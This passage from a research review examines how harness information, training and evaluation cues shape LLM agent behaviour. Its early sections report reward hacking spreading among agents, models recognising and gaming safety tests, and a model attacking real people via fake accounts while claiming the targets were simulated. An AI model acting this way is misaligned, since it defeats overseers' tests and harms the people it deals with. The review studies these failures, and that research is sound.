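*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how other agents' conduct affects an agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

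Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions in every condition ended with the same rules, including "Do not modify, delete or bypass tests" and "Do not special-case test inputs." An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

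Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The harness labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so it accepted cheating submissions and rejected correct ones.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents produced these cheats themselves, so some of the gap may come from problems that made every agent more likely to cheat. Vaid controlled for this in later experiments by planting the same record and changing one part at a time.

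Besides the cheat, two parts of the information mattered a great deal: the label, and a sentence telling agents that the harness accepts code if it passes the visible tests. That sentence was among the team's instructions, but it counts as information because it describes how the harness works and could be false. The table combines results from three of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
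|---|---|
| No cheat and no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, with the acceptance sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with neither a label nor the sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat without a label, with the sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

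The rule against cheating was the same in every row, but the share of agents that broke it ranged from 6% to 96%, one of the largest effects of information in the experiments on agents. Comparisons across experiments are only approximate, and the agents in the second row worked alone while those in the first belonged to teams.

The table also shows that the acceptance sentence alone made cheating common, so a good part of the headline contrast between lone agents and teams comes from that sentence and not from the teammate. The teammate still matters. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

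### What rejecting the cheat changed

Agents copied a cheat less often when the record labelled it as rejected, but most still copied it, so the harness's approval was not the only reason for the copying. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

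Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and some agents said so in their reasoning, for example that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". It also supplies a method, since every correct solution failed and the cheat was the only working code in view. The method seems to matter a lot, because 64% of agents copied a cheat without any sign of approval, and permission seems to as well, because 44% cheated without seeing one. If permission is part of the explanation, the information partly worked by changing how agents understood the rule, since an agent that sees the harness accept forbidden work has some reason to doubt that the rule is meant seriously.

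The internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, gives modest support for this. Vaid trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. Both scores are well above zero, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain.

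The form of the cheat also mattered. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Similarly, in the purchasing project, an agent's own booking line influenced it more than a summary with the same content did.

### Warnings, and the limits of the result

No condition removed or reworded the rule, so the experiments show how other information changes the rule's effect, but not how much the rule itself contributes. The closest thing to an added instruction was a warning in the team's chat, in which an honest teammate named the faulty test and repeated the rule. When the cheat was unlabelled, this warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, a second warning nearly eliminated cheating. Warnings were much less effective when other information in the context contradicted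 them. After the harness had accepted the cheat, 82% of warned agents still cheated, compared with 20% of agents given the same warning when the cheat was unlabelled.

A purely factual correction could also help. When the record included a note that the test was wrong, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44%. The share also roughly halved for GPT-5.6 Terra, to 32%, but fell only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

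Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents for as long as it stayed in the context. When the record for one problem showed an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. A harness can therefore limit this effect by starting a new conversation.

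Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But this happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so exposure to a cheat doesn't always lead agents to adopt it.

The model matters even more than the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. The same information can therefore reverse one model's conduct and leave another's unchanged. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites another team that found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's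 models are generally immune. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test that honest work could never pass. Agents with an honest way to succeed might have less reason to copy a teammate's cheat.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may state its suspicion in its reasoning, or the suspicion may be visible only in its internal activity. The cues can be obvious, such as a line announcing a benchmark, or subtle, such as company emails that seem a little too convenient to be real.

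In at least some tests, models now very often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure for the model is 43% of transcripts in its automated behavioural audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The two figures come from different tests and count different things. Anthropic counts a transcript only if an automated judge, using readings of the model's internal activity, connects the suspicion to a specific choice the model made.

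The trend isn't perfectly steady. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found less unprompted suspicion in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The trend also extends beyond American models. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts.

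Testers increasingly say that models' awareness of being tested limits what they can conclude. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no extreme misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think its tests gave much evidence about alignment, according to a passage of the system card that Ivanov quotes. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated.

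### Stated suspicion and behaviour

These rates don't show that suspicion changes what models do. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it concluded it was in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such pattern in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario. It voiced suspicion in 12 of 20 runs and covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the 8 runs in which it voiced none. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

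Anthropic's 43% covers only cases in which suspicion influenced a choice, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model that mentions the test and then acts as it would have anyway is much less worrying than one that would otherwise have cheated. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that stated suspicion had risen significantly with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

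### Experiments that change the suspicion or the cue

Researchers have to vary an agent's suspicion themselves to find out whether it causes better behaviour. They have done this in at least three ways, only one of which changes the information the harness supplies.

One method is to edit the model's reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this method in a study of training against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer doesn't share. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour increased. When they inserted such reasoning from another of the model's transcripts, covert behaviour decreased. This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the action, although text presented as the model's own thoughts may influence it more than a report from outside would.

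A second method suppresses the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, as Zvi describes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model then cooperated modestly more with harmful system prompts and misuse, while other evaluations changed little. This may mean that the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, noticing something artificial about a request may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it might notice the same thing in real use. The suppression also reduced stated suspicion more than unstated suspicion, so the results may understate the full effect.

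The most direct method is to change the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Runs with cheating, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
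| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line saying that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour" is information, because it makes a claim that could be true or false and gives no order. It reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths, which makes it a nearly ideal example of information changing behaviour. The line may still suggest what the developers want, since a benchmark that measures behaviour presumably rewards good behaviour. It hardly changed Fable 5.1's behaviour, so the newer model either interpreted the hint better or gave it more weight.

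The result is tentative, as peralice says. It comes from a few days' work on one task, chosen because the added line seemed the most revealing of several changes tried on earlier models. Fable 5.2 had cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's collection of deliberate traps, but that low rate may partly reflect how easily it recognises a trap, since in a separate check it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a weakness in its grading.

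### When the suspicion makes behaviour worse

An agent that believes nothing is real can also lose a reason for restraint. During a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

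In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In these cases, its stated belief that the targets were simulated looks more like a justification for the attack than its cause. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

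The effect of a test cue may therefore depend on how the model interprets it. A harness could indicate a test by telling an agent that its behaviour is being measured, which gives it a reason to behave well, or that the people it deals with are simulated, which suggests that harming them has no real consequences.

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in this situation, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

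## Agents trained with state information

The line about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, so the effect of information depends on the model that receives it. Training is one source of such differences. Developers often train a model in a harness that adds the same few lines to every input, such as the agent's location or the object it is holding. If they later remove those lines, the agent may do worse, either because it needed the information or because it learned during training to rely on a familiar cue.

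### How training creates dependence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions from better attempts more likely. A common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then every action in that attempt receives the credit

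$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

Positive credit makes the model more likely to repeat the actions when it receives a similar input, and negative credit makes it less likely to. Suppose success earns 10 points, failure earns 0, and 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.3, so each successful attempt gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6.

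This credit doesn't depend on how the agent knew what to do. If the input always contains "Carrying: mug 1", the agent can succeed by reading that line and never has to work out from its history what it is holding. Training then strengthens the link between the line and the right action, but gives the agent little practice at acting without it. An agent trained without the line, however, has no chance to learn how to use it.

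Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher's choices depend on a line in the input, the student can learn the same dependence.

An agent can also come to depend on the wording and layout its harness uses. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), models trained in a single harness make more formatting errors when the format for tool calls changes, and do worse when the history is arranged differently. They may also fail to plan for themselves if the training harness controlled when they reflected or stopped.

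### Separating useful information from dependence

Suppose an agent trained with a line of state information completes 80% of tasks with the line and 50% without it. A second agent, trained and tested without the line, completes 70%. We need the second agent's result to divide the first agent's 30-point loss into two parts. Retraining without the line could recover 20 points, so those reflect the agent's dependence on the line, while the other 10 reflect the value of the information.

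Four studies each ran some of the necessary tests. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) trained a separate agent for each harness. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon et al., 2026) and *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi et al., 2026) removed information from trained agents without retraining them. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) removed information from a model before training it.

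In the table, "with" and "without" refer to whether the agent had the information during the test. The first two rows give the percentage of household tasks completed. The last two give recall, the percentage of relevant documents that a search agent found. An empty cell means the study has no comparable test.

| Study | Untrained model | Trained with the information | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
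| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 with, 7.4 without | 77.9 with | 55.4 with, 55.6 without |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.7 with, 3.0 without | 63.4 with, 40.3 without | |
| Jiang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | | 58.4 with, 51.3 without | |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | 76.3 with, 46.7 without | 79.8 with | |

No study completed the row, so none can measure dependence exactly. None compares the information with an instruction either, so these losses can't show whether the information or the instruction matters more.

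### Adding information before or after training

Kim and colleagues used ALFWorld, the simulated household from the experiments on written instructions, and converted its commands into 13 tools. Their poorest harness gives the agent its goal, its location, the step number, the latest observation and a one-line description of each tool. The middle harness adds a list of the tools that would currently work. The richest also lists what the agent is carrying and describes each tool at length, including what the agent must do before using it. The richest harness therefore adds both state information and guidance to what the middle one provides.

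In the clearest result, switching to the richest harness after GRPO training in the poorest made no difference, although the richest harness raised the untrained 7B model's success by 22 points. An agent trained in the richest harness from the start scored 22 points higher than the one that switched. Some tasks require the agent to examine an object under a lamp. One tool's rich description includes the solution, which is to turn on the lamp while holding the object. With this description, the untrained model succeeded at 18% of these tasks, the agent trained with it at 86%, and the agent trained without it at none. Training had apparently taught the last agent a routine that it followed despite the new information.

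The size of this effect depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues also trained agents with GiGPO, which credits individual steps separately by comparing actions that agents took in the same situation. A 7B agent trained this way in the harness that supplied the least information scored 82.2% when tested in the one that supplied the most, close to the 86.9% scored by an agent trained there.

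Extra training can recover part of the loss. A 3B agent trained with GiGPO scored 67.6% when it first received the richest harness and 75.9% after 100 more training steps in it. An agent trained in that harness for all 500 steps scored 82.1%.

The researchers then changed the tools without changing what the agent could do. In a mild change they renamed the tools, and in a stronger one they merged the 13 tools into 5. For example, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The table shows the success rates of the 7B agents in percent.

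| Training method and harness | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, poorest | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO, middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO, richest | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO, poorest | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO, middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO, richest | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

The untrained model scored 13.5% with the merged tools in the same harness, compared with 2.7% after training, so training made the agent worse at using an unfamiliar interface. Agents trained in the poorest harness often invented commands such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`. However, each agent kept its own harness during the test, with the text updated to match the new tools, so agents in richer harnesses had more help with the new format. We therefore can't tell how much of their advantage came from training.

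Richer information also helped agents with kinds of task they had not trained on. After training with GiGPO only on tasks that involve placing two objects, 7B agents completed 28.8% of all household tasks in the poorest harness and 73.4% in the richest. Their success on tasks that involve cooling an object rose from 0% to 51.4%. The rich description of the cooling tool mentions the fridge, whereas the short one mentions only the need for a "receptacle".

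Whether the smaller model needs a harness for training to work at all depends on the training tasks, though the paper's abstract presents the need as general. Kim and colleagues found that when the 3B model trained only on cleaning, heating and cooling, GRPO had no effect in the poorest harness but raised success to 69.7% in the richest. After training on every kind of task, the same model reached 56.0% in the poorest harness. The failure on the narrower set may follow from the formula for credit, because the untrained 3B model never completed a cleaning, heating or cooling task in the poorest harness, so training had almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

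A smaller experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, isolates state information best. The two harnesses differed only in a line that listed the product options the agent had already selected. The agent could also work these out from its history. Separate 3B agents were trained on each harness with GiGPO. Those with the line bought the right product 65.3% of the time, and those without it 54.7%. After a change of tools, the rates were 61.9% and 33.5%. Because each agent was trained for its own harness, these gaps reflect the value of having the line during both training and use, rather than dependence on it.

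### Training an agent to use the harness's lines

Choi and colleagues deliberately trained small agents to act on what the harness reported. They also used ALFWorld, with a harness that can add these lines:

| Line | Content | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The agent's location, what it is holding, and which places it has and hasn't visited | Every step |
| Visit | When the agent arrived and how many commands it has carried out there | Every step with a known location |
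| Budget | "Step 21 of 30", plus an order to finish when few steps remain | Count at every step, warning near the end |
| Failure | A report that an action had no effect, plus an order to choose another | After repeated failures in the same state |
| Stall | "Nothing new has been observed for 5 steps. You are not making progress." | After five steps that lead to no new state |

Most of this is information, meaning statements that could be true or false, but the budget warning and the failure line also contain instructions.

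Ordinary distillation was a poor way to teach a student to use these lines. With one method, average success was almost the same whether the student had trained with them (43.5%) or without them (43.1%). Choi and colleagues therefore asked the teacher for two actions at each point, $a^+$ with the lines and $a^-$ after deleting them. They trained the student to prefer $a^+$ by comparing

$$\Delta = \frac{\log \pi(a^+ \mid x)}{|a^+|} - \frac{\log \pi(a^- \mid x)}{|a^-|}$$

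Here $\pi$ is the student's probability for an action, $x$ is the input with the lines and the student's own reasoning, and $|a|$ is the action's length in tokens. Training raises $\Delta$ by reducing the penalty $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. If the lines don't change the teacher's action, $\Delta$ is always zero and the student learns nothing from the comparison. The teacher's two actions differed at 15.5% of the points in ALFWorld, partly because of random sampling. The researchers also dropped any comparison in which $a^+$ contradicted the harness's records, for example by using an object the agent wasn't holding.

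This training changed how the student responded to the same text. After a failure report, it avoided the failed action 91% of the time, compared with 61% before any training and 53% after a standard form of distillation. The student also completed more tasks than its much larger teacher, Qwen3-8B.

The experiment by Choi and colleagues gives only weak evidence that training makes an agent dependent on the lines, even though the experiment seems designed to produce such dependence. They tested the trained student without the lines and did not retrain it. On 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, its success rate fell by 23 points, from 63.4% to 40.3%. The teacher, which had no special training with the lines, also fell, by 13 points, from 51.5% to 38.1%, so the lines are useful even without such training. Chance could easily explain the 10-point difference between the two losses. On 140 tasks in familiar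 rooms, the losses were nearly equal, at 13.6 points for the student and 12.1 for the teacher.

Choi and colleagues also hid one group of lines at a time. Success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 63.4% to 56.0% without the failure and stall lines, and to 37.3% without the situation, visit and budget lines. They suggest that the student had partly absorbed the lesson of the failure and stall lines but still had to read the current state from the harness. This makes sense, because "try something else after a failure" is a general habit that a model can store in its parameters, whereas the agent's location differs in every task. If so, training could replace many standing instructions more easily than it could replace state information. However, the failure and stall lines also appear on fewer steps, so hiding them removes less text.

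### Search agents without their displayed state

Jiang and colleagues trained a search agent whose harness keeps a working memory. The memory contains the documents found so far, the agent's ratings of their importance, the claims it has checked, and a list of names and dates that appear in several documents. They trained the agent first to imitate GPT-5.4 running in the same harness, and then with reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 had received guidance on each turn, such as an instruction to verify a document before rating it highly, so some of the agent's habits came from that guidance.

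The researchers then switched off one part of the harness at a time on 100 questions, without retraining the agent. They report the drops as relative percentages, but the table gives the actual share of answer documents the agent found.

| Part switched off | Answer documents found |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Importance ratings | 61.4% |
| Shortening of search results | 62.0% |
| Automatic selection of the first results | 62.4% |
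| List of shared names and dates | 63.1% |
| Tool for verifying claims | 64.1% |
| Tool for reviewing earlier documents | 64.1% |
| Removal of near-duplicate documents | 67.8% |
| All of these | 62.4% |

Of these changes, only hiding the list of names and dates simply removes state information, and it lowered performance by 3.6 points. The agent found more answer documents with everything switched off than with only the importance ratings switched off, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

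Switching off parts of the harness also seemed to change what the agent did. On questions that the full system solved and a reduced one failed, the reduced system's share of actions spent on searches was 3 to 7 percentage points higher. Reading and verification fell to between a half and a sixth of their level in the full system. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent reverts to a broad, shallow search. They may be right, but they examined only questions that the reduced system had failed. Failed runs may involve more searching and less reading even with the full harness. A second run of the full system would show how its own failures differ from its successes.

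Without retraining, these losses could mean either that the information is useful or that the agent has come to depend on it. Jiang and colleagues separately estimate that the harness adds about 4 points of recall with the same language model, so at least some of its value probably doesn't depend on their training.

The agent also needed an incentive to use its working memory. During reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues gave it a small reward for using a variety of tools. Without this reward, the agent mostly searched, and its recall levelled off at about 53% instead of 60%, although it had the same information. Similarly, in the budget experiments by Lamb and colleagues, agents adjusted to a displayed count only after training that penalised exceeding the budget.

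Wang and colleagues report the largest loss. Their search harness rebuilds the model's input before every decision, and the input contains the search plan, the chosen documents, other candidates and past searches. Removing this structured state reduced average recall from 76.3% to 46.7%. The 76.3% matches their results for the model before training, so the loss can't come from a dependence that their training created.

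It probably also overstates the value of a structured display. The harness normally repeats only a few recent interactions, so an agent without the structured state may have had almost no memory of its search. That agent scored 46.7%, close to the 44.8% from a single search with no agent. The same untrained model scored 62.3% and 64.7% with two other search methods. The structured harness scored 12 to 14 points higher than those methods, but it also differed from them in other ways.

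Removing the enforced limits on the agent's actions reduced recall only to 74.0%. Under these limits, for instance, the agent could only read or select documents after a search. The prompt also told the agent to select documents after each search, and this instruction presumably remained when the limits were removed, so the small loss doesn't show that instructions are unimportant.

Training in this harness raised recall to 79.8%. The teacher was a copy of the same model that was also told how much of the evidence the agent had found and whether it could safely stop. The student learned to imitate the teacher's decisions without receiving this information, so it gained some of the benefit without needing the information later. The same training added only 0.8 points with one of the other search methods.

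### Moving a trained agent to another harness

Agents keep only part of what they learn when the whole harness changes. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-30B in three harnesses, in percent.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| In all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the other two harnesses. Training in all three gave better results in every harness, but it left no unfamiliar harness to test on, so the result doesn't show that training in several harnesses prepares an agent for new ones.

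Two other studies did test transfer to unfamiliar harnesses, with mixed results. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found modest gains in the harnesses used for training, but in an unfamiliar harness the model did not do significantly better than it had after its earlier training on examples. *Harness-S* (2026) reports better transfer. It trains a model to solve tasks in its basic harness that it could previously solve only in modified versions of that harness. The resulting 4B agent beat other trained versions of the model in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it scored lower there than in the harness it had trained in.

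*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined the agents' behaviour as well as their scores. Agents trained in many harnesses were better than those trained in one at the skills needed to operate in different harnesses, including keeping track of state, reading observations and recovering from errors. An agent needs these skills when its harness no longer handles those tasks for it.

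These experiments change tools, formats and displays together, so they can't show how much an agent depends on any one fact. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more suitable method, in which developers build many small harnesses from interchangeable parts so that they can vary one mechanism at a time. With this method, a developer could leave a state line out of some training runs, which would give the agent a reason to learn both to use the line and to manage without it.

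## Changing the whole harness: benchmark scores and software updates

Most people who use agents change the instructions, information and tools all at once, by switching harnesses or installing an update. Comparisons of whole harnesses therefore can't separate the effect of information from the effect of instructions, but they can show how much the harness matters compared with the model. Researchers disagree sharply about how much it does.

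### The argument that the harness can outweigh the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice between models of similar strength. A model gets all its information about the current task from the harness, so it can't correct a mistake until the harness supplies evidence of it. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't get this evidence any sooner.

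One objection is that a stronger model can make up for a poor harness, for example by running the tests itself. In the purchasing project, agents that reasoned before replying did something similar by working out from the transcript which steps had been done.

Public scores give the argument some support. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. But public harnesses come from different teams and differ in many ways, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment with three models in three harnesses. They ran each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

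| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness never compresses the history or retries a failed tool call. The improved one does both and shortens the tool descriptions. The full one adds a self-check after each step, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier state.

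Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by at most 5. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. However, the researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ, which would produce a high ratio on many benchmarks. These choices suit their claim, which covers only models of similar strength, and they don't present 7.8 as a general figure.

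They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine possible comparisons when the harness changed. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A dramatic recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, five of which appear below.

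| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both harnesses present the same games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations.

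This comparison is about as close as a whole-harness comparison gets to changing only the information. The main difference is how much of its earlier thinking the agent still has, and the score gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The effort setting hardly mattered when the agent had that history. However, this information is the agent's own history, not a status report from the harness.

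OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests why. When an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, kept its reasoning, it needed less thought before each move because it didn't have to work out the game again every turn, and it followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI then made a second change: when the context filled up, it condensed the conversation instead of dropping the oldest material (rolling truncation).

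One reason for caution is that OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so some of the loss in the Standard harness may come from removing reasoning the model had learned to rely on. OpenAI's interest in showing its models at their best is a weaker reason, because ARC Prize itself reported both sets of results for Astra. The benchmark also no longer distinguishes between good harnesses, because by November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%.

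### Finished coding harnesses

A difference between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) made this comparison for Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a small harness whose only tool is a command line. They ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and four of those models on most of the remaining tasks. They cut off internet access because, in early runs that allowed it, the agents had downloaded the original human-written fix in 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models.

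On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval excluded one of more than 1.2 points in either direction.

Some combinations of model and harness did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code asked the model to continue when it hit the limit, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, though this increase could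 be due to chance.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, and the lead appeared in both runs. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes the study's first version, which covered five models and in which the only clear effect was that OpenCode scored lower. Adding two more models overturned the impression that OpenCode was simply the worst of the three harnesses.

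In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether models perform better in their own company's harness than in a neutral one. Arjmandi used 80 private programming tasks, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, and ran each task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with models from any company. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents.

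These results are weaker evidence of equality than Liu and Han's. For Opus 4.8, the 95% interval runs from a 10-point disadvantage for Anthropic's harness to a 7.5-point advantage, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that users would care about. Arjmandi also deliberately included many tasks on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had disagreed, so the averages don't represent performance on ordinary work.

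The near-tie for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on 61 tasks from software repositories and 24 points ahead on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks. For each model, the harnesses' success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and chance could explain most of the gaps. The harnesses differed more clearly in how their agents failed. In Goose, agents mostly stopped without a solution. In OpenHands, they often submitted a wrong solution or used up their turns, and in OpenCode they more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with equal scores can therefore leave the user with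 quite different work to do.

### What the extra tokens cost

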